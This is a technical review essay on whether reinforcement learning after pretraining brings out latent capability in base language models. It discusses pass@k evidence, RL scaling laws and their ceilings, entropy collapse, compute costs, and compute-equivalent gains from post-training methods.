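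Problems that a model never solves give it nothing to learn from, as we saw with R1-Zero, which might be why ordinary RLVR rarely expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. In each of three rounds, they sampled 256 answers per problem to find the edge of the model's ability. They then fine-tuned it on a teacher's solutions to about 20 problems near that edge, and finally applied reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty.

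The curriculum raised pass@256 on three mathematics tests by an average of 9.8 points across five models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a base model had failed 256 times, the curriculum made 226 solvable. The number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the models must also have become unable to solve 38 that they could solve before.

It is hard to say whether this was elicitation or teaching. The teacher's solutions could have added something new, but about 60 examples is very little to learn from, and a skill that appears after so few was probably already latent in the models. If so, pass@256 underestimated their latent capability. Some of the baseline scores also look wrong. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the model that Wen and colleagues used to judge competition solutions, scored 0% on AIME 2024 at one attempt and 15.2% on MATH500. The test set-up may have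 cut its answers short or parsed them incorrectly. In that case, part of the improvement could come from learning to finish in the expected format.

### Combining old skills

Yue and colleagues used tests on which the base models already did well at large k. Yuan, Chen and colleagues argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025, published at ICLR 2026) that this left RLVR little to add. They built a task that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. They wrote 25 functions that transform a string of text, gave them meaningless names such as "func_16", and taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each one does. Then they hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning to train the model to apply two functions in a row.

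After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, the model got better at longer chains it had never practised, using functions held out of that training. Its accuracy rose from 5% to about 30% on chains of three functions, and from 1% to 15% on chains of four. Pass@k also rose substantially on hard chains where the starting model had been near zero. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same two-function problems barely helped with longer chains.

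A model that starts solving a problem it used to fail may only have become more reliable at each step. In an example from Wang and colleagues, raising accuracy on each of five steps from 30% to 70% raises success on the whole chain from 0.24% to 17%. The weaker model has only a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, so the improvement could easily look like a new ability.

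However, reliability doesn't explain Yuan and colleagues' result. When they applied reinforcement learning to single functions only, the model reached about 90% on those. If solving a chain only required getting each function right, the model should have solved about 81% of two-function chains and 73% of three-function chains. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function chains and almost none of the three-function chains. Putting the functions together was a separate skill, and the model learned it only when training rewarded it.

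It is less clear whether reinforcement learning can build that skill from nothing. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model that had seen two-part problems during fine-tuning learned through reinforcement learning to solve problems with three to five parts, while a model that had learned only the separate parts didn't improve at all. *Select and Improve* notes the tension with Yuan and colleagues' result. Yuan and colleagues used a general-purpose model that had surely seen functions inside functions in ordinary code, so reinforcement learning may have extended a skill the model already had.

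Pass@k can underestimate a model's latent capability because it misses combinations of skills that the model almost never produces, even if the model has each skill and needs only brief training to combine them.

### New routes or rare ones

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that reinforcement learning lowered the same models' pass@1,024 on some tasks and raised it on others. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on 48,000 mathematics problems. Most often, especially in mathematics, pass@1 rose and pass@1,024 fell. On BoxNet puzzles, which the base model rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1,024 from 34% to 51%. The training contained no BoxNet puzzles, so training on mathematics probably strengthened some general skill that BoxNet also needs. Adding programming problems to the training reversed the direction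 of the change in Qwen's coverage on a programming test, so the effect depends on the training data as well as on the model.

They also compared how Qwen solved problems before and after training. For 240 questions, they took 16 answers from each version and had a language model sort them by strategy. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search.

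Sixteen answers are too few to show that a route is absent from the base model, so the 12.7% may not reflect new strategies. A route that the base model takes 5% of the time will be missing from 16 answers 44% of the time, and even one that it takes 17% of the time will be missing 5% of the time.

Suppose a base model takes one main route 84% of the time and eight others 2% of the time each. A batch of 16 answers will contain 3.2 different routes on average, close to the 3.24 that Cheng and colleagues measured. If we draw a second batch from the same model, without any training, about 11.6% of its answers will follow a route missing from the first batch. So a figure like 12.7% could arise almost entirely from rare routes that the base model already had. A good control would be to draw a second batch from the real base model and count the answers that follow new routes in the same way.

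The faster search on the programming question is different. It went from 0 of 16 answers to 11 of 16, so it must have become far more common. But the base model might already have been using it one time in ten. In their mathematical model, Cheng and colleagues explain gains and losses in coverage by changes in how often an AI model picks each strategy, without any new strategies.

### Better answers without training

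If RLVR mostly makes existing solutions more frequent, better sampling from the base model might have the same effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling. The method raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescales the results, which makes already likely answers much more likely.

Power sampling differs from the usual method of lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose an answer can start with A or B. Starting with A leads to one possible answer, with probability 0.4, and starting with B leads to three, with probability 0.2 each. Lowering the temperature by the same factor of four raises the probability of each first step to the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for A and 0.6⁴ for B, so it picks B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each whole answer to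 the fourth power, giving 0.4⁴ for A and 3 × 0.2⁴ for B, so it picks A 84% of the time. It favours first steps that lead to one likely answer over those that lead to many less likely ones.

Nobody can compute this exactly for long answers, because there are too many of them. Karan and Du approximate it by repeatedly choosing a random point in the answer, rewriting everything after it, and using the base model's own probabilities to decide which version to keep. This takes about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling, but no training and no checker. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B at a single attempt, where the GRPO model had trained on mathematics:

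| | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% |

At large k, power sampling also kept up with the base model on MATH500, while the GRPO model fell behind. This is good evidence that much of what RLVR adds on MATH500 was latent. But most of the gain comes from lowering the temperature, which suggests that the 49.6% starting point greatly understates how well the model performs under sensible settings.

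Power sampling did much worse on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that it scored only 2 to 4 points higher than low-temperature sampling on MATH-500 for three base models. On the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025, it was no better overall than always taking the most likely next token. RLVR, by contrast, raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 10.0% to 19.3% on 120 AIME problems.

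Zhang and colleagues then looked for the source of that gain. They generated answers with the base model, but wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, they used the trained model's. This changed only about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% on its own. A single opening word can't supply mathematical ability, so that part of the gain was certainly latent. The rest is less clear, because 4% of a 6,200-token answer is about 250 tokens, and the trained model's choices at those points could add knowledge of how to proceed that the base model lacks. Even if the whole gain was latent, making the base model's likely answers even more likely wasn't enough to bring it out.

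### From pass@k to the size of the pool

In Yue and colleagues' experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 10.2% with one attempt per problem and 69.1% with 256. Its latent capability was therefore about 59 points, as measured by 256 attempts with a perfect checker. RLVR used 14 to 18 of those points. This is evidence that one round of RLVR does not exhaust a base model's latent capability, at least for small models and the methods of 2025.

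However, the 59 points may be too high or too low as an estimate of what better training or other methods could achieve. Some of the successes may be lucky guesses, and others may depend on a checker, because a model that finds the right answer once in 256 tries may be unable to recognise it. But pass@256 also leaves out any capability that a short course of training or a scaffold that checks each step could bring out.

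Comparing an old base model with a new one is harder still. The test has to be difficult enough that neither gets close to 100%. Models given the same number of attempts can also use different amounts of compute. In Zhang and colleagues' AIME tests, the trained model's answers were twice as long as the base model's. Pass@k needs a reliable checker and many attempts that each take little compute, so it suits contest problems much better than research or software projects that take hours.

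Access to base models is again the biggest obstacle. The language models in these experiments have at most 32 billion parameters, and many have far fewer. Some developers of open models publish their base models, but developers of the strongest closed models seldom let outsiders use theirs. Outsiders can sample the finished model many times to estimate roughly how much it could still gain from more attempts and a good checker. But they can't tell how much the base model could do, or which of its rarer solutions post-training suppressed.

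## Whether reinforcement learning on one base model reaches a limit

One round of RLVR on Qwen2.5-7B used between a quarter and a third of the latent capability that 256 attempts had revealed. A developer would keep training to get the rest, but at some point the score stops rising. This could mean that the base model has no unused capability left, or that this training method has stopped working. A graph of score against compute looks the same in both cases, but only the first would support the depletion view.

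### A law with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a reinforcement learning run on a fixed model and fixed training problems with this law:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and R(C) is the model's average score on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. R₀ is the score at the start, and A is the upper limit that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

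With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6, B = 1 and C_mid = 1, the score is 0.40 after 1 unit of compute, 0.56 after 10 and 0.60 after 100. The first 10 units add 36 points and the next 90 add only 3. With B = 2, the model would reach 0.60 after 10 units, but the ceiling would be the same.

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU hours to find out which choices in the training recipe change the limit, A, and which only change how fast the model approaches it. Most runs used mathematics problems to train a model with 8 billion parameters that had already been fine-tuned on written-out reasoning. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 held-out problems, sampling 16 answers to each.

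Calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Reinforcement learning at this scale uses one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and the two compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of those probabilities, so small rounding errors distort it. The higher precision reduced the mismatch. A developer who saw the first run level off near 52% could easily have concluded that further training could not improve the base model, even though another 9 points were possible with the same base model and problems.

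The loss function, which turns rewards into changes in the weights, also moved the ceiling by a large margin. So did several choices that cost more compute:

| Change to the standard recipe | GPU hours to half the gain | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (batches of 768 answers, up to about 14,000 tokens each) | 2,542 | 61.0% |
| Batches of 2,048 answers | 10,909 | 64.5% |
| Answers of up to about 32,000 tokens | 11,272 | 64.5% |
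| A larger model, Llama 4 Scout | 4,242 | 71.0% |

Three repeats of the standard run suggest an error of about 2 points in the ceiling, so the gains from bigger batches and longer answers are probably real. Both changes make the model improve more slowly at first, so a team with a small budget would have rejected them.

Other choices, such as how to average the loss over answers and how to scale the rewards, mainly affected speed. The two groups overlap, however. Khatri and colleagues list the choice of training problems among those that affect speed, but in their own short comparison, dropping problems that had become easy also raised the ceiling.

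Their next experiment is the best support for the depletion view. They combined all the best choices into one recipe, then undid them one at a time and trained each version for 16,000 GPU hours. Every version ended within 2 points of the same ceiling, including the one without the 32-bit fix. Once a recipe is good enough, further changes seem to gain little, so 61% may be close to the most this model could reach with that batch size and answer length.

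Their longest run used 100,000 GPU hours, about as many as R1-Zero, but trained a far smaller model. A curve fitted to the first half of the run accurately predicted the second half. This was an easier test than it sounds, because the model had made 93% of the gain that the curve predicts with unlimited training by the halfway point, and 98% by the end.

### Why early data cannot show where the ceiling is

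Early in a run, C is much smaller than C_mid, and the law is close to

$$R(C) \approx R_0 + (A - R_0)\,(C/C_{\text{mid}})^B$$

The data then determine only the ratio of A − R₀ to C_mid^B. A run with a low ceiling and a small C_mid can have the same ratio as a run with a high ceiling and a large C_mid. In this invented example, both runs start at 20% and have B = 1.

| Compute | Ceiling 60%, C_mid = 1 | Ceiling 100%, C_mid = 2 |
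| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 23.6% | 23.8% |
| 0.2 | 26.7% | 27.3% |
| 1 | 40.0% | 46.7% |
| 10 | 56.4% | 86.7% |
| 100 | 59.6% | 98.4% |

At 0.2 units of compute, the runs differ by 0.6 points, which is less than the noise in most tests. At 10 units, they differ by 30 points.

The middle of the curve can be just as misleading. Several works from 2026, among them Meta's account of its Muse Spark model, use a log-linear law instead:

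$$R(C) = R_0 + B_{\text{lin}} \log(C/C_{\text{ref}})$$

C_ref is a reference amount of compute, and under the log-linear law every tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. In the run with the 60% ceiling, the score is 33% at half a unit of compute, 40% at one unit and 47% at two. Each doubling adds 6.7 points, so the log-linear law fits these three scores exactly. At 100 units, however, the law predicts 84%, while the true score is 60%. The law has to fail eventually because no score can exceed 100%, but it cannot be used to predict when that will happen.

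Real runs have the same problem. Khatri and colleagues also fitted a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run. The estimated ceiling was 100% when they left out the first 1,500 hours and 74% when they left out the first 5,000. Their own law gave 64.5% both times, close to where the run levelled off. However, they considered only ceilings between 45% and 80% when fitting it, so it could not have given a higher one.

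Cheng and colleagues compared the saturating and log-linear laws on two runs that started from Qwen3-14B-Base. Over the first 200 steps, both laws fitted almost perfectly, with an average R² above 0.99. They then continued the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while the run on mathematics and programming levelled off. Both runs used the same base model, so the levelling off can't simply mean that the base model had run out of unused capability. The test also covered only a near doubling of compute, while people use the log-linear law to predict the effect of tenfold increases.

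Whether progress appears to level off can also depend on how it is measured. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained small game-playing networks and rated them with Elo, the chess rating system. The ratings rose steadily with each tenfold increase in compute and could be predicted far ahead, while average game scores could not. A percentage score on a fixed test must also flatten as the remaining problems run out. This can't fully explain why a model stalls at 64.5%, unless many of the remaining problems are faulty or far too hard.

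### How a run uses up its own exploration

Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries, so once its attempts lose variety, the model stops finding anything new to learn. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, tracked this variety using entropy, the model's average uncertainty about its next token. Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when the split is 90–10, and zero when the model is certain.

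They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and did nothing to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in score came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. By step 800, the figures were 94% and 93%, so the last two thirds of the training achieved very little. Score and entropy followed a simple relation:

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

Here H is the entropy, and a and b depend on the model and the training problems. e^H is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so it is 2 for an even split between two tokens and 1 when the model is certain. The score rises linearly as e^H falls, and reaches its maximum, b − a, when the model has no uncertainty left. Cui and colleagues fitted a and b to only the first 36 steps and predicted the scores over the next 200 steps to within about a point on average. Different reinforcement learning algorithms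 followed the same curve.

Entropy falls because training usually rewards what the model already prefers. For ordinary policy-gradient training, the change in entropy per step is approximately

$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \pi(a)\cdot \text{adv}(a)\big)$$

where π(a) is the probability of a choice, adv(a) is how much better than average its reward is, and η is the step size. Suppose a model picks one method 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. If the common method is right and the rare one is wrong, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. If the rare one is right, entropy rises. A pretrained model's confident choices are mostly good ones, so the first case dominates, and the model gradually stops trying alternatives that it might need for harder problems. In one search agent described in *What Broke & Why*, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250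 steps, and the agent stopped exploring.

However, a run that has lost its entropy is weak evidence of how much latent capability is left in the original weights. Cui and colleagues trained those weights again with a penalty on the small share of tokens that lower entropy most. verl's *Recipe*, part of the documentation for a training library, reports that ordinary GRPO took Qwen2.5-32B to 21.8% on AIME 2024 and 16.2% on AIME 2025. With the penalty, the same base model reached 36.8% and 30.8%. The first run therefore plateaued about 15 points below scores the base model could reach. Cui and colleagues attribute the ceiling to the loss of entropy rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

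According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), how fast entropy falls also depends on the variety of the training data, how outdated the answers are by the time the model learns from them, and the clipping threshold. This threshold limits how far one update can change a token's probability. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.2%, so rare tokens take a long time to become likely. A popular fix, Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit.

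Keeping entropy up isn't enough to keep performance improving. *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025) reports that Clip-Higher prevents the collapse but that performance still stalls later. In the verl results, Clip-Higher raised the average score of Qwen2.5-32B by only 1.4 points, compared with 6.4 for the penalty. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small and large batches lost entropy at nearly the same rate per step, but the large batches gave much better results. Entropy loss is one reason runs stall, but the formula probably holds only for recipes like Cui and colleagues'.

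### The price of going further

Even if reinforcement learning has no limit, it could become too expensive to continue. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025), Toby Ord used charts OpenAI had published for its reasoning models o1 and o3 to estimate how much compute it requires. The charts plot scores on versions of the AIME contest against compute on a logarithmic axis.

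| What OpenAI increased | Factor | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inference compute for o1 | 100 | 20% to 80% | 30 |
| Reinforcement learning for o1 | 100 | 33% to 66% | about 17 |
| Reinforcement learning across o1 and o3 | 10,000 | 26% to 88% | about 16 |

Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raised scores by about half as many points as a tenfold increase in inference compute. Matching 100 times more inference compute would therefore take about 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The finished models o1 and o3 fit this rate. o3 had about 10 times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o1 needed roughly 3 times as many tokens to equal it. The gap between o3 and GPT-5 is similar, but Ord used this pattern to infer the tenfold increase in training, so it isn't independent evidence.

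Part of the difference may come from longer answers. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, then 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps. A score that rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of steps would then rise half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

Ord also argues that reinforcement learning has helped mainly by making long reasoning useful. With the same number of tokens, Claude Sonnet 3.7 was only slightly better than Sonnet 3.6, its likely starting point. But Sonnet 3.7 could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which brought a much larger gain. The exchange rate therefore can't hold everywhere, because a model has to learn to use long reasoning before more inference compute can replace further reinforcement learning. Otherwise, an early version of o3 could match the finished one just by writing more.

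Ord then extends the estimate to pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier research put the equivalent increase in inference compute at about 1,000 times. Ord doubles the number of tenfold increases, from three to six, which gives a million times more reinforcement learning. In the October version of the essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected perhaps one more jump in reasoning, from another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. By November, Ord had changed this to one or two jumps, from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

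The returns may be poor because each reward carries so little information. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, 2025), Ord estimates that pretraining supplies about 3 bits of information per token. In reinforcement learning, a model can generate 10,000 tokens, or more than a million for long tasks, before it receives the single bit in a right-or-wrong verdict. Ord warns against relying too heavily on this comparison, because one bit about success may be far more useful than several bits about the wording of a web comment.

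The research group Epoch AI replied in February 2026. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference compute is often the cheaper route for tasks a model can already solve, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer outputs productive. It disputes the figure of 10,000. The slopes come from a few points on charts whose compute axes had no numbers, and better algorithms can change them. As an example, it notes that the slope for Khatri and colleagues' recipe was more than twice that for GRPO. (Ord's November version does include a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on the axis, which answers part of the first objection.)

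The estimate depends heavily on that slope. If better algorithms doubled it, matching 100 times more inference compute would take 100 times more reinforcement learning instead of 10,000, and a jump like those between GPT generations would take 1,000 times more instead of a million. Epoch AI acknowledges that Khatri and colleagues worked with much less compute than OpenAI, so nobody outside OpenAI can say whether it has had a similar improvement. Ord's general point about how much compute reinforcement learning needs looks sound, but his specific numbers are poorly supported.

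Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini used 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, while GPT-5.2 used 5 million to reach about the same score that December. After allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell by a factor of about 3 in eight months. Epoch AI roughly estimates that such costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 a year.

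Neither side's evidence shows that OpenAI's base model is running out of unused capability. In Ord's charts, the score keeps rising by about the same amount for each tenfold increase in compute, with no sign of a ceiling. But the definition of the pool includes a budget, and if each further gain takes ten times as much compute as the last, the pool within a developer's budget is much smaller than the pool that exists in principle.

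### Products that kept the same base model

OpenAI may have unintentionally run the largest experiment of this kind. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) report that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all use GPT-4o's base model. They attribute 18 months of improvement entirely to post-training and more reinforcement learning. GPT-4o scored 9.3% on AIME 2024, and Ord reads o3's score on a version of the same contest as 88%. If the report is right, a base model from 2024 had enough latent capability for more than a year of frontier progress.

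Kourabi and Patel cite no OpenAI source for their claim that the models share a base model, and their own account gives reason to doubt that reinforcement learning alone produced the gains. They describe OpenAI feeding data from its projects back into mid-training, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Mid-training can teach a model new material, so GPT-5 may have started its reinforcement learning from better weights than o1 did, even if both descend from GPT-4o. The later models also reason for much longer, which may account for some of the gains. This history is evidence that the base model had a lot of unused capability in 2024, but it isn't enough to determine how much was left by the time of GPT-5.

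Cursor, which makes a code editor, offers a clearer case on a smaller scale. According to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of the company's announcement, Cursor applied 20 times more reinforcement learning to the pretrained model behind its first Composer. Composer 1.5 did better on Cursor's internal tests, especially on hard tasks. This is evidence against a low limit for the base model. But Composer 1.5 also gained the ability to reason before acting, so some of the improvement may come from extra inference compute.

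Cursor confirms that its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 also share a base model, Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For Composer 2, Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a mix with a lot of code and then applied reinforcement learning. For Composer 2.5, it started again from the same Kimi checkpoint, with more training, more complex tasks and new learning methods. Because all of these changed together, the improvement doesn't show what additional reinforcement learning would have done by itself.

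Cursor has worked on pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. It found that a lower pretraining loss led to better results after reinforcement learning. When it announced Composer 2.5, it was also training a much larger model from scratch with 10 times more total compute. It may have done so because reinforcement learning on the older base model was producing smaller and smaller gains, or simply because it could now afford a better base model.

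### How much compute goes to post-training

The developers of the strongest closed models rarely publish how they divide their compute, so the evidence available in late 2026 consists mostly of outside estimates. Kourabi and Patel put post-training at under 5% of pretraining compute for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at launch, and at around 5% for Alibaba's Qwen models. By contrast, a chart that xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggests that reinforcement learning had caught up with pretraining in compute. Ord thought in late 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. Kourabi and Patel, however, believe that Google's post-training for Gemini 3 was still small compared with other developers'.

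The figures for Cursor are higher still, but the sources are weaker. Digital Applied, a consultancy, reports that post-training for Composer 1.5 took more compute than pretraining its base model. In a later article, Digital Applied (2026) repeats an estimate by DataCamp that Cursor's own training made up about 85% of the total compute for Composer 2.5, which would be almost six times the compute used for the base model. The 85% may include continued pretraining, in which case the share for reinforcement learning would be lower.

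| Model | Post-training compute relative to pretraining | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | just under 4% | DeepSeek's published GPU hours |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | under 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Qwen models | about 5% | Analysts' estimate |
| Grok 4 | about 100% | xAI's launch chart |
| Composer 1.5 | over 100% | Second-hand report |
| Composer 2.5 | about 570% | Third-hand estimate |

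Some of these ratios are based on GPU hours, and others may be based on arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which leaves chips partly idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that it uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pretraining. The same number of GPU hours therefore means less arithmetic in reinforcement learning than in pretraining.

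These ratios cover only a small part of a developer's spending. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs, including pretraining and post-training, made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, were 12.3% and 22.6%. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. Some of those experiments must have been aimed at improving post-training, so the cost of the final run understates the cost of bringing out latent capability.

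The cost of scaling reinforcement learning further depends on the ratio of post-training to pretraining. At R1-Zero's ratio of 4%, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total training cost by about 35%. Once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. The developer could spend that money on a larger base model instead, and so may stop scaling reinforcement learning on the old one long before it reaches any ceiling.

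## Whether gains from post-training have shrunk since 2022

Rising costs may stop a developer from training an old base model further with one method, but the depletion view is about all methods. It holds that post-training of every kind has been using up latent capability, so each new kind of method should have brought out less than earlier ones did. Developers have adopted enough new methods since 2022 to make this prediction testable.

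### The record of past unlocks

Chain-of-thought prompting has a model work through a problem in steps before answering. Instruction tuning combines fine-tuning on good responses with reinforcement learning from human preferences, and OpenAI's InstructGPT was the first large example. Developers also taught models to use tools such as calculators and web browsers, and built scaffolds that let a model act as an agent. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to teach models to reason at length productively, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

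These methods help with different tests, and five points on one test may be harder to gain than twenty on another. The compute-equivalent gain, or CEG, puts them on a common scale:

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

C is the pretraining compute of the model that uses the method, and C′ is the pretraining compute another model would need to get the same score without it. For example, Google trained PaLM models with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters on the same amount of text, so the larger one took about 9 times as much compute. On two sets of arithmetic word problems, the smaller model with chain-of-thought prompting scored higher than the larger one without it, so the CEG was at least about 9.

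*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) made the first systematic estimates of this kind, using other researchers' published results. Most methods had a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 5, and many had one above 20, while the fine-tuning they needed typically cost less than 1% as much as pretraining. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* extended the measure to reasoning training. It fitted a curve of score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's earlier models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

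| Method | First results | CEG | Cost | Routine by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | About 9 or more on several tests, less on others | Up to 10 times the inference compute | 2023 |
| Instruction tuning (InstructGPT) | 2022 | Over 3,900 for following instructions, over 130 on three other tests, none on many | 0.3% of pretraining compute | 2023 |
| Tool use (WebGPT, Toolformer) | 2021–2023 | About 13 to over 20 on suitable questions, none on translation | 0.01% to 0.1% of pretraining compute | 2023 |
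| Agent scaffolds (LATS) | 2023 | Over 10 on a programming test | About 80 times the inference compute | Elaborate ones still are not |
| Reasoning training (o1) | 2024 | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Probably under 20% more training compute, plus much longer answers | 2025 |

The dates in the last column are approximate. They suggest that a successful method usually takes a year or two to become routine.

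The largest figure in the table falls from over 3,900 in 2022 to about 10 in 2024, but this is poor evidence that the unused capability of base models is running out. The 3,900 comes from multiplying two estimates, 30 for fine-tuning and 130 for reinforcement learning. It also measures how often people preferred the model's responses, which is what the training was designed to improve. The largest gain from reasoning training is smaller, but reasoning training helps on a wider range of tasks. Of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, only about 10% showed essentially no improvement, although its collection is skewed towards tasks with answers that are easy to check.

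The estimates are also too rough to show a trend. Most are lower bounds, because researchers usually know only that a small model with the method beat a larger one without it. PaLM's largest version had too little training data for its size, which makes chain-of-thought prompting look better than it was. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with newer models, they found smaller gains. A CEG can also be huge simply because extra pretraining does little for a particular test. For Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google fine-tuned on mathematics, one way of calculating the CEG gives 1,700 on competition problems, or 1.2 million with majority voting. On easier word problems, the same calculation gives 5, or 6 with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high.

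The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) can't be calculated for some scaffolds, because no amount of pretraining would let a bare language model browse the web or run code. Any comparison of CEGs may therefore leave out the most useful scaffolds.

The table is evidence against one strong version of the depletion view, in which earlier methods had nearly exhausted what post-training could bring out. GPT-4o already had instruction tuning and could reason in steps when OpenAI trained o1, yet reasoning training produced another factor of 10. However, GPT-4o was also a much better base model than GPT-3 or PaLM, so the unused capability may have been large from the start, or newer base models may have added more.

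The compute needed to unlock capability has risen more clearly. Most of the early methods used less than 1% of pretraining compute, while reasoning training for o1 may have used up to 20%. According to Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, reasoning training can't keep growing as fast as it did between o1 and o3. Once it makes up most of a developer's training compute, it can grow only as fast as the total, which grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 10 equals about 20 months of compute growth.

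OpenAI seems to have found post-training the better investment in 2025, even at the higher cost. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on scaling post-training on a smaller model. This choice suggests that post-training could still produce substantial gains.

### Whether old methods wear out

Davidson and colleagues suspected diminishing returns when developers combine several methods on the same task, but had too little data to test this. They also thought some methods might give only one-time gains. Taking the most common of many answers, for example, is such an obvious idea that there may be no much better version to find. Other methods have improved repeatedly. Training a second model to pick out correct solutions had a CEG of over 26 on one mathematics test. Checking each step of the reasoning, instead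 of only the final answer, later added a factor of about 8 on another test.

A method can also stop helping because developers have built its benefits into the model. If a model reasons in steps by default, asking it to do so adds little. Goemans and colleagues observe that basic tools and prompts bring diminishing returns as models improve, while complex scaffolds can bring increasing ones. So a new method can leave little to gain from a simple one while making another more useful, as reinforcement learning did for extra inference compute.

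Reasoning training shows how closely methods can depend on each other. Using Claude models, Epoch AI attributed about half the gain to the training itself and half to longer thinking. Because the two effects multiply, a total CEG of 10 corresponds to a factor of about 3 from each. This split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic has not confirmed.

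### Capability boundaries over time

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied thousands of post-trained models together, because comparing a few famous methods leaves out most of what people do with base models. They collected about 5,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and tested about 2,400 more. They compared each model's score with the pretraining compute of its base model. The capability boundary is the score that the best post-trained models reach at a given amount of pretraining compute.

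They did not simply take the highest score at each level of compute, because a single strange model could then distort the result. One model with "Benchmaxx" in its name scored 48% on hard mathematics, while the next best model from the same 1-billion-parameter base scored 8%. Zhang and colleagues instead estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, using this curve:

$$q(z) = y_0 + \frac{L}{1 + e^{-(a + bz)}}$$

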